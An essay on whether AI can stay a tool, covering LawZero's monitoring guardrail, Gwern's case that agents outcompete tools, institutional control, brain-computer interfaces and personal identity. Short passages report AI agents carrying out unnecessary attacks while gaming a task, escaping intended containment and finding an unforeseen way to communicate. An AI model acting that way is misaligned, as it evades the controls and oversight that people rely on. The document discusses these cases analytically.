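Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing capacity in Canada.

LawZero had not announced a trained Scientist AI by late November. It had published theory and some experiments on other people's models, including one in which language models could identify the sentence whose internal activity the researchers had disturbed. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail that monitors agents such as Claude and blocks actions it rates as too risky. In that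 role it would supervise systems that may have goals of their own rather than replace them.

### Why tools turn into agents

Karnofsky thought tools should be "our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work". *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* compares this view with the replies it received. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered that a safe tool would not be trivial to build, and that it wasn't obvious developers would choose to build one. In an essay first published in 2016, Gwern went further and argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools and would outcompete them commercially.

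Gwern's commercial argument starts with the delay people cause. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human supervisor causes half the delay can at most double its speed while she stays. As the AI improves, people may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, Gwern reports that from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that customers mostly want the result, such as reaching a destination rather than getting excellent directions to it.

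The spread of agents in 2025 and 2026 supports him on this. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs software, a month later. Bengio said at Davos that year that agents were where companies could "make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". In January 2026 he told Fortune that agents' abilities had progressed "in an exponential way".

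Gwern's other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from, while a system with a fixed dataset can't. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would. The training of coding models fits this argument, since they run code and learn from the results. But Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on, which it can make without steering anything outside itself. The component of Scientist AI that proposes explanations makes choices of this kind too. Choosing experiments is different, because the experiments then have to be carried out, and a pure predictor would have to leave that to people or another program.

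He also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. The agents at Hugging Face hadn't learned this, since they carried out attacks they didn't need for full marks.

LawZero's own plans may be the best evidence that Gwern was right about demand. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), recorded in April, Bengio said he believed the honest predictor could become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that its researchers are working on agents, and that the July proof doesn't cover them. Bengio's design would put the agency in code that people can read rather than in the weights, which would be a real improvement, but the system would no longer be a tool in Karnofsky's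 sense. Wiblin notes that critics argue the approach would be less technically solid in practice. They also think the most capable systems are advancing so fast, and are so expensive to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

### Control from outside

Suleyman's own design, a subordinate and mostly specialised AI that he calls *humanist superintelligence*, depends on limits that people choose. In medicine, such a system might use a patient's scans and history to suggest a diagnosis for a doctor to consider. This roughly combines Drexler's narrow services with Karnofsky's rule that people take the actions, and it has the same gap. A diagnostic system rewarded for matching old medical records might learn to predict what doctors write instead of what patients have.

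In his essay on model welfare, Suleyman also calls for collective norms to stop companies from using training documents that teach models they may be conscious. Such norms might well prevent a model from demanding rights, but they wouldn't prevent goals that come from rewards, since the CoinRun agent developed its goal that way without ever reading anything about itself.

Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disasters can slow the move to agents. Airliners have had autopilots for decades, but regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more heavily on institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this doesn't require a technical breakthrough. They propose audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each system only the access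 its job requires, all methods familiar from other industries. They expect such supervision to make up a growing share of human work. They also think companies have a commercial reason to provide it, because a badly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes.

On this view, people can control a system without first proving that it has no goals. A bank limits how much cash each teller can reach and counts the tills at night, without checking what the tellers privately want. "Tool" then describes how people manage an AI, so an AI with learned goals could still be a tool.

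The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their agents off the internet, and both failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that these were ordinary failures of containment, which better engineering and stricter rules can fix. But the bank's precautions work because auditors understand roughly what a teller could do, whereas OpenAI had not expected its agents to find a way to communicate. If systems become much better at evading controls than people are at designing them, what the systems are trying to do will matter again.

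### What would support the design claim

Showing that AI can stay a tool in the stricter sense would require an example of a very capable system that acquires no goals of its own in training or in use. Learned goals matter most here, because a system could do harm by pursuing them even if it never endorsed them and had no stake in them. Today's chatbots can't serve as the example, because companies run the same models as agents. A weak predictor wouldn't be enough either, since it might be harmless only because it can't do much.

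If LawZero trains a Predictor that forecasts and reasons as well as the best agents, researchers could give it questions with bets attached, like the one about giraffes, and check whether its answers change when they swap the causes. They could also connect it to tools, leave it running for weeks on tasks it can't complete, and look for aims that recur across many unrelated tasks. They would have to repeat these tests after each round of further training, because any round could introduce a new goal. Passing wouldn't prove that the Predictor has no learned goals, but it would be the first direct evidence that a highly capable system can lack them.

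## What merging through brain interfaces would require

Even a very good tool stays separate from its user, but Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all proposed connecting human brains to AI so that people would become part of a superintelligence instead of having to control it or compete with it. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, but brain-computer interfaces already work in people, so their results can be used to test the case for merging.

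### What Kurzweil, Musk and Altman predicted

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeated two predictions from his 2005 book, that AI will reach human intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with machines by 2045. He described how this merger could happen in a 2014 talk, which Subsense (2026) quoted when it announced him as an adviser. He said nanotechnology could "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning.

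Human-level AI in 2029 wouldn't guarantee a merger in 2045, because finding out what a device does to living brain tissue over ten years would still take ten years. Kurzweil could say that such an AI would do most of the remaining research, and that may be right for the computing side.

People often feel that their thoughts are much richer than anything they can say or type in the moment. According to a review that Bownds (2025) reprinted, Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, calls this the "bandwidth problem" and wants to solve it with a direct link between brain and computer. (Bandwidth is the rate at which a channel carries information.) He thinks people will need a faster link to keep up as machines get faster. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) quotes Musk's hope from 2017 that "If we achieve tight symbiosis, the AI wouldn't be 'other'".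 Musk hoped it would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a set of deeper brain structures involved in emotion and memory.

Altman argued in *The Merge* (2017) that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humanity might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) He gave no date of his own for the merge but reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075. He also thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media feeds, and that becoming close friends with a chatbot could be one form of it, though these are merging only in a loose sense.

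In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres, a critic of the whole project, contrasts this with Altman's 2017 post. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because Altman saw merging as a way to avoid replacement, and an implant could be a tool that augments people. But in 2017 he described only two outcomes, a successful merge or fading away, and left out the possibility that humanity would simply keep getting better tools.

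### From a signal to a command

Neurons communicate by short electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close enough to a neuron can pick up its spikes, and a computer can count them. Suppose a paralysed man has an implant in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. To calibrate it, he watches a target on a screen and tries to move his hand towards it. One neuron fires 40 times a second when he tries to move right and 10 times when he tries to move left. Another does the opposite. The computer can then use a simple formula:

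speed to the right = k × (A − B)

where A and B are the two firing rates and *k* sets the sensitivity. With *k* at 10 pixels, rates of 40 and 10 move the cursor right at 300 pixels a second, and rates of 10 and 40 move it left just as fast. The man sees where the cursor goes and corrects it, as anyone does with a mouse. This formula is a *decoder*, a program that turns brain signals into commands. Real decoders combine many more channels, and many of them use neural networks.

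A decoder for text has an extra step. It looks for the sentence that is most probable given the signal, and by Bayes' rule

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right measures how well the sentence fits the recording. The second is how likely anyone is to write that sentence, which a language model can estimate. The first factor determines the output when the recording is clear, but when it is poor, the decoder relies on the language model's estimates and may produce a fluent sentence the person never had in mind.

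Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives or learns something. This is much harder than reading from it. A decoder only has to find a pattern that goes with the person's intention, and it can ignore other brain activity. If it makes a mistake, the user notices and tries again. A writing device has to create a pattern that the brain will treat as meaningful, but nobody has catalogued these patterns, and they differ between people. An electrical pulse also excites many of the cells around the electrode at once, including cells that normally do different jobs. Researchers can train a decoder on thousands of sentences because they know what the person typed, but to find out what a stimulus did, they often have to ask the person.

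Sending information into the brain works when the message is simple or the wiring is well understood. Cochlear implants have long sent sound to the auditory nerve, although users usually need months of practice to follow speech well. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which brain stimulation gave the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch and better control of the arm. Implanted stimulators can also interrupt epileptic seizures or ease Parkinson's disease, but they do this by correcting the brain's rhythms, not by sending it information.

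Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a skill this way. A pianist's ability depends on the shape of her hands, the strength of her muscles, what she expects to hear and how she corrects a wrong note. If an engineer copied the activity of her cortex into a beginner's, the beginner's brain would still be connected to different hands. Stimulation might help the beginner learn faster, but she would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts and concepts could be written directly into the brain, which matters more for joining a mind to an AI.

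### Implants in late 2026

Noland Arbaugh received the first Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a round piece of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

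Neuralink measures cursor control with a game of clicking on targets in a grid. In 2024 it reported that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits a second, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. This is a large gain for someone who had been using a mouth stick. The electrodes carry signals about intended movement out of his head, but he still sees the computer's output with his eyes. Vance's description of him as having AI "fused right into his brain" goes further than this.

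By November 2026, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application for approval. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. The announcement didn't give the trial's size or length, and the implant remains experimental. China's regulator has already approved one implanted interface, made by Neuracle, as 钱 (2026) reported in July in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车*.

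Other implants decode speech. In 2023, Stanford researchers published results from a woman with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. When she tried to say sentences, their decoder produced 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong when using a large vocabulary. Implants for typing now get fewer than 2% of words wrong, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

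These medical results come from a small number of people. Will Biederman, who designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants and now runs a competitor, estimates the total for all implanted interfaces at around one hundred people. None of the speeds above exceeds what a healthy person can reach with a mouse, a keyboard or a voice. The devices are meant to restore lost abilities, and merging would require much more.

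Neuralink has planned more than it has demonstrated. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design that would avoid pushing wires into the cortex, where every thread displaces tissue. Engineers would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain. The new cells would grow into the brain, and the device would record their activity with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. The design would address the problem that electrodes excite too many cells at once, but the patent doesn't show that it works in a person.

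### Reading from outside the skull

Few healthy people want brain surgery, so a merger on the scale Kurzweil expects would probably need a device that works without it. The best published attempt at decoding text without surgery is Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine healthy volunteers for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The volunteers heard each sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text. A scanner around the head measured the weak magnetic fields their brains produced, a method called magnetoencephalography (MEG).

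The system got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% for the best participant, for whom it decoded about half of the sentences with at most one wrong word. Adding the language model reduced word errors from 55% to 39% but raised character errors from 28% to 31%. By Bayes' rule, the weaker the evidence from the brain, the more the output depends on which sentences are likely under the language model. For the participant with the worst results, the system decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs", a grammatical sentence that came almost entirely from the language model.

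The earlier version of Brain2Qwerty was reading brain activity, not working mainly from the rhythm of typing. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the brain recordings with artificial signals that kept the same timing windows. Character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected by chance. The second version no longer receives the time of each keystroke, though nobody has reported the same control test on it.

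Brain2Qwerty mostly reads activity in the motor cortex as the fingers move, which is a long way from reading thoughts. This also creates a practical difficulty. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the system learns from typing, which its intended users can't do. The system also doesn't yet work in real time.

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, and they saw no sign of a ceiling. This is encouraging, but each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If going from one hour of data to ten produces a certain gain, the next equal gain requires a hundred hours, and the one after that a thousand.

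Conduit, a start-up that Bashkansky joined from OpenAI in July 2026, is betting on that kind of growth. It collects large amounts of brain data without surgery and trains models to predict what a person was writing. Bashkansky reports the same logarithmic improvement but gives no error rate. She compares the present stage to the era of GPT-2, an early language model. She forecasts that people will control AI agents through a headband in 2027, and that by 2035 devices that write to the brain will make the AI feel like "a sixth sense and another limb". She calls these dates optimistic but highly plausible.

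Several companies are trying to read brain activity with ultrasound. Active neurons draw more blood, and sound waves sent through the skull scatter off red blood cells, so a device can map activity by tracking blood flow. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. MEG covers the whole brain but at low resolution. Ultrasound might offer both coverage and detail. In June 2026 Aleph published a very detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. But the image shows anatomy, and Aleph hasn't yet shown that it can decode anything from it. Blood flow also lags behind the neurons by a second or more, which is a drawback for a faster link.

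Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech, Biederman's company, was recruiting healthy volunteers for its first human study in October. The volunteers will do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. Merge Labs, which Altman backs, is also working on an ultrasound interface. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* cites a reported valuation of $850 million before the company had fully launched, which is evidence of investor interest, not of a working device. Gestala, a Chinese company, has a more modest first goal, treating chronic pain, and promised clinical data by the end of 2026.

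Subsense, the startup Kurzweil is joining, is at an earlier stage than most of these. Its users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. When reporting *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Oreskovic (2026) saw only a non-working mock-up of the cap. The company had raised $27 million and was experimenting on mice. To meet Kurzweil's timeline, it would have to get from there to his synthetic neocortex in 19 years.

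### How many bits a person produces

Musk's argument can be checked with some arithmetic. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A letter chosen at random from 26 would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and a letter that the reader already expects carries little information. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English has only about one bit per letter. If a word has five letters, then speech at 150 words a minute carries

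150 × 5 × 1 / 60 = 12.5 bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) made the same kind of estimate for many other activities. For each one, they asked how many different results a person could have produced and how long it took to select one. They ignored differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

| Activity | Bits a second |
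|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

Zheng and Meister concluded that people operate at about 10 bits a second. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits a second. The brain thus discards nearly everything it receives, and the researchers don't know why it keeps so little. They think the feeling of a rich inner life is partly an illusion. A scene seems sharp everywhere because people can look at any part they wonder about, but dinner guests who close their eyes can describe surprisingly little of the room.

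One reason for caution about the headline number is that the table's highest figures are about four times as large. For speech, the method probably explains the difference. The estimate of 39 bits a second takes only the previous syllable into account, so it counts some information as new that a listener would have predicted from the rest of the sentence. The high figure for reading is harder to explain. But even if 40 bits a second is right, it is tiny compared with the speed of an ordinary internet connection.

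Another objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a maker of brain implants, has calculated an example. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and the brain sets them ten times a second, then

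14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second

This calculation has the same flaw as counting 4.7 bits for every letter. A knee can't jump at random between ten positions every tenth of a second, and its position depends heavily on the hip and on where it was a moment ago. The true figure must be lower, though probably still well above 10. Sauerbrei accepts the low estimate for conscious tasks and memories. Paradromics concludes that if the mind is slower than the body, input and output aren't what holds people back, which does little to help it sell its faster interface.

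Jiang objects that all these measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't exclude a faster stream of thought that never gets out. Musk's argument depends on this possibility. The evidence against it is indirect. People who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded spend about as long studying the cube beforehand as turning it, and if their hands were the bottleneck, the studying should be much quicker. Jiang adds that the brain evolved to control a body and works at the body's pace, so there was little reason for it to plan a thousand times faster than muscles could act. Neither argument is conclusive, and an interface that recovered such a stream would refute both.

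### Whether a faster link would help

If a person forms thoughts at a rate T and a link can carry them at a rate L, then what gets through is limited by the slower of the two:

rate = min(T, L)

Suppose T is 10 bits a second. Someone who communicates at 1 bit a second because of paralysis could become ten times faster with a better link. A healthy person who talks to a computer already has a link of about 12 bits a second, so a link that carries a billion bits a second would not make them any faster. If T were 40, that person could become at most about three times faster. This is why, according to Jiang's summary, Zheng and Meister half-jokingly predicted that typing through an advanced Neuralink might one day be about as fast as making a phone call.

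AI agents make the sending side matter even less. The programmer at the online shop can tell her agent to "make the test pass", which is 18 characters, or about 18 bits, and takes less than two seconds to say. The agent can then work for hours, because she doesn't have to explain how code and tests work. She spends most of her time reading what it did and deciding whether to accept it. If she spends two minutes of a half-hour session giving instructions and 28 minutes checking the results, an infinitely fast link from her brain to the computer would shorten the session by about 7%.

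To help with the other 28 minutes, the interface would have to write information to the brain. But the optic nerve already provides a wide channel for this. Zheng and Meister estimate that it can carry up to 100 million bits a second, and a screen can use it without surgery. The programmer is limited by how much of this she can take in, and electrodes that delivered the agent's report to her visual cortex would face the same limit. They would improve on a screen only if they let her understand the report without slowly reading it and thinking it through, and nobody has shown how to do that.

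Bashkansky offers a different reason for wanting a link. In one of her scenes set in 2027, she is confused by the labels on some graphs, and her headband detects this and has the AI fix them. She would have noticed the problem anyway, but might not have bothered to type a request. An interface could carry many small reactions like this one, and people do lose time to things they never get round to asking for. How much it would help depends on how far people trust it. Jiang notes that a decoder may pick up words that users considered and rejected, or impulses they were suppressing. If users have to confirm each message, the link is only as fast as their decisions. If the software sends messages automatically, as in Bashkansky's scene, some won't be what the user meant, though a language model will have phrased them convincingly.

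The best reply to the bandwidth objection is that merging would rely on signals below conscious awareness. The two halves of a person's brain work as one mind, connected by about 200 million nerve fibres. If each fibre carried 10 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for a typical neuron in the cortex, the connection would carry 2 billion bits a second, almost all of it without the person noticing. Musk makes a similar argument with his comparison to the cortex and the limbic system. On this view, the conscious mind can stay as slow as it is now, as long as much more happens unconsciously.

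I think a merger in the strict sense would have to look something like this, but it makes the engineering much harder.

A thousand electrodes amount to one for every 200,000 of those fibres. The fibres also grew along with the brain, so each half learned from infancy to use the other's signals. An adult would have to learn to use a machine's signals in the same way. Cochlear implant users do this for sound, which is a reason for some optimism, but they are relearning a sense that brains evolved to have.

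### What advocates would have to demonstrate

A fair test of writing information to the brain would use content the person couldn't guess. A page of 2,000 letters holds about 2,000 bits, and most people can read it in about a minute. Researchers could send an unfamiliar page to someone's brain while she had her eyes closed, then ask her questions about it. If she received the page in less than a minute and answered as well as people who had read it, the interface would have conveyed the text faster than a screen can. Making her see a flash of light or feel pressure would fall far short of that standard.

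The device would also have to be safe enough for healthy people. Someone who can't move or speak may reasonably accept brain surgery to be able to control a cursor, but a healthy person would risk infection, bleeding and scarring for a much smaller benefit. Healthy people would also need to know how the implant or the particles behave after ten or twenty years. A trial in patients with ALS can't fully establish whether the device is safe enough for healthy people, because the balance of risk and benefit is so different for those patients.

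Even safe and rapid writing to the brain would only give people a better way to receive messages. To test for joint thinking, researchers could have volunteers solve difficult problems with the same AI model, once through a screen and keyboard and once through the interface, with equal time to practise. They would also have to test the AI alone. If it did as well without a person, the person would be adding nothing, however close the connection felt. Advocates would need to show that a person and an AI connected by the interface can solve problems that neither the AI alone nor the same pair using a screen can solve. That result would still leave open whether the mind that solved the problems was the person's own, and who controlled it.

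## Whether a merged mind would be the same person, and whose goals it would have

Suppose a woman could have an AI joined to her brain, and together they could solve problems that neither could solve alone. Before agreeing to the operation, she would want to know whether she would still exist afterwards, and whether the new mind would want what she wants now. These questions are separate because she might survive with someone else's goals, or die and leave behind a mind that shares all of hers.

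### One neuron at a time

Kurzweil thinks people already outlast the matter they consist of. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, quotes him comparing himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream", which can last for years while the water keeps changing. He said that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month. He exaggerated, because neurons keep their DNA for life, but much of their material turns over. If a person is a pattern, she could survive in silicon that keeps the pattern.

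*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, describes how engineers might move the pattern. A tiny device attaches to a neuron and learns to imitate it. Once the imitation is good enough, the device takes over the neuron's job, perhaps using radio to pass the processing to a computer. Engineers repeat this until no neurons are left. Chalmers asks whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

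Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, had already argued that a silicon brain would be conscious if its chips did exactly what neurons do. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He supposes for the sake of argument that such a brain would feel nothing. Then he imagines himself at a basketball game with a headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Engineers could turn his brain into the silicon one by replacing a few neurons at a time. Somewhere along the way his experience would have to disappear, either suddenly or gradually.

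If the experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a vivid experience of the game and none at all. Engineers could turn the experience on and off by swapping that neuron for a chip and back again. Chalmers thinks no known law of nature works like this.

If experience faded gradually as chips replaced neurons, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might see pale pink instead of bright red and feel a twinge instead of a headache. But Joe's chips do the same work as the neurons they replaced, so he would still exclaim at bright uniforms and complain of a headache. He would be rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he was feeling. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe too, so he concludes that experience would probably remain throughout.

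The argument relies on Joe being a good judge of his own experience. People may be good judges in normal conditions, but having half a brain replaced isn't normal. Someone who dismisses what a silicon robot says about its feelings has little reason to believe Joe, since chips produce much of what he says.

The argument also assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to organise themselves in the way consciousness requires. In that case, Chalmers would be right that a silicon duplicate of a brain would be conscious, but nobody could build one. People who think only living things can be conscious might then accept his principle.

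Schneider thinks surgeons could test chips directly. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a test in which surgeons would replace tissue that supports some part of consciousness, such as vision, with a chip and ask the patient what had changed. If the patient reported losing that part of experience, that would show the chip was a poor substitute. But the test couldn't detect a chip that copied the neurons perfectly and produced no experience, because such a chip would also copy the neurons' contribution to what the patient says.

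### Lena and her copy

The mind that results from the surgery might be conscious and still not be the person who went in. Chalmers points out that an exact twin of him would have the same kind of experiences but would still be someone else, since he could die while the twin lived on.

Suppose engineers replace 1% of Lena's brain each month, the rate in one of Chalmers's examples. After 100 months none of the original is left, but it is hard to say when she would have died. If Lena after one month is still Lena, and Lena after two months is the same person as Lena after one, and so on, then the woman at month 100 is Lena too. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing one particular 1% killed her. Since engineers could divide that 1% into smaller and smaller pieces, anyone who denies it would also have to say that replacing a single neuron killed her, even though people lose neurons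 all the time and survive.

Now suppose at month 50 the clinic also scans Lena and builds a duplicate, with living tissue and chips in the same places. Both women wake up remembering Lena's childhood and the consent form. One continues the monthly replacements. Which of them is Lena depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

| What makes someone the same person | The woman who continues the treatment | The copy |
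|---|---|---|
| Keeping the original brain tissue | Perhaps Lena at month 50, but not at month 100 | Not Lena |
| Having the same mental pattern | Lena | Also Lena |
| Having the same pattern and a continuous path through space | Lena | Not Lena |
| Being the closest continuation of the earlier person | Lena | Lena only if the other woman is dead |

The second row can't be right as it stands, because two women in different rooms thinking different thoughts can't be one person. Schneider calls this the reduplication problem. She illustrates it with Jake Sullivan, a character in Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move him into an android. The scan works and the android is healthy, but Jake is still in the scanner and still dying. She concludes that Kurzweil's pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person.

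Requiring a continuous path, as in the third row, gives the answer most people would expect. But Schneider thinks this requirement would rule out uploading as a way to survive. The requirement also makes the location of Lena's new parts matter. She follows a continuous path like anyone else if the chips are in her skull, but it's much less clear where she is if they send the processing to a data centre, as Chalmers's radio version might and Kurzweil's synthetic neocortex in the cloud would.

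By month 100, neither woman has any of the original brain. If replacing tissue with chips is fatal, Lena has died without leaving a survivor. If it isn't, the two women's claims differ only because one had her parts replaced while she went on thinking and the other came out of a machine. Chalmers gives a lot of weight to an unbroken stream of consciousness and is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

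Chalmers is less sure about an instant replacement. If Lena survives when the replacement takes 100 months, she should also survive when it takes an hour, or a second, so it's hard to see why doing it instantly would kill her. But that amounts to destroying her and building a copy. The copy at month 50 doesn't seem to be Lena while the other woman is alive, and it would be strange if the copy became Lena because someone in another room died. One of these arguments must be wrong. Chalmers leans towards optimism, though he would hesitate before undergoing the procedure himself.

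Other philosophers also disagree. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, while 31% thought the person would die.

### Dying without anyone noticing

In November 2026, Fortune printed Schneider's warning below Kurzweil's remarks about expanding who we are. She had written that people who radically enhance themselves may be ending their lives without knowing it. Nobody else would know either, because the person who wakes up would have the original person's memories, answer to the same name and truthfully report feeling fine. Even thousands of such reports would therefore be no evidence that anyone had survived.

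Kurzweil's remarks don't meet this objection, because they are about humanity, which could go on expanding while every individual who took part died.

Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They want regulators to make such clinics explain the dispute about identity to customers, much as hospitals offer counselling before genetic tests. They also provisionally recommend choosing biological enhancements over ones that replace brain tissue. This advice is sensible for healthy people, who have a lot to lose, but less helpful to someone like Jake Sullivan, who will die soon anyway and might reasonably gamble on Chalmers being right.

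### Parfit's reply

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people were wrong to worry about identity. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he considers operations that replace 30, 50 or 70% of his body's cells with exact duplicates. If he survives when surgeons replace nothing but not when they replace everything, there should be a point in between where replacing one more cell would make the patient a different person. Nobody could find that point, because every patient would wake up believing he was Parfit.

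Parfit argues that there is no such line. Unless people have souls, or something similar, a person's existence consists in facts about a body and a series of thoughts and experiences. If someone knows all of these facts and still asks "but is it me?", the question is about words, as it would be if they could see every tree on a hill and asked whether the trees made up a copse. On this view, there may be no right answer about who is Lena at month 100, even when all the facts are known.

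According to Parfit, Relation R is what matters. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) describes this relation as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering last summer or still intending to finish a book, and continuity means overlapping chains of such links. "With any cause" means that a scanner can carry the links forward as well as a brain can.

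In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that a scanner on Earth sends his blueprint to Mars and damages his heart, so that he will die within days while his replica lives on. The replica promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit admits that he would find this poor consolation, but he argues that his prospects are about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit (1987) repeats the claim. On his view, Lena would be losing very little if the scan at month 50 had damaged her heart.

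That is hard to believe, though perhaps only because people have never had to live alongside copies of themselves. Even if Parfit is right that both women have what matters, someone still has to decide which of them owns the house and which is married to Lena's husband. Chalmers notes that most people would side with the original.

All these arguments also leave out the mental changes that merging would require. In Chalmers's gradual replacement, each new part does exactly what the old one did, so at month 100 Lena is no more intelligent than she was at the start. To become part of a superintelligence, she would have to change, probably a great deal. Chalmers thinks she could survive this as well, if engineers upgraded one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

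Small changes add up, however. Suppose each month's upgrade breaks 2% of the remaining links to the original Lena, such as her memories, habits and wishes. The share left after 100 months is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Every month Lena would feel almost exactly like herself, but by the end only about 13% of the direct links would be left. Parfit imagined a similar series of operations that ended with a replica of Greta Garbo. The replica was clearly not Parfit.

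Few people at eighty still want what they wanted as children, but their goals change mostly because of what they live through and choose. Many of the changes in Lena's goals would come from whoever supplied her upgrades.

### Otto's notebook

An AI might become part of someone's mind without replacing any of the brain. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark described a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes that the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

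Clark and Chalmers thought an object had to meet certain conditions to count as part of a mind, which *Enacting Media* sums up as reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility. Otto's notebook meets these conditions because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and accepts what it says without checking. They also considered requiring that Otto had consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, but they were less sure about this condition.

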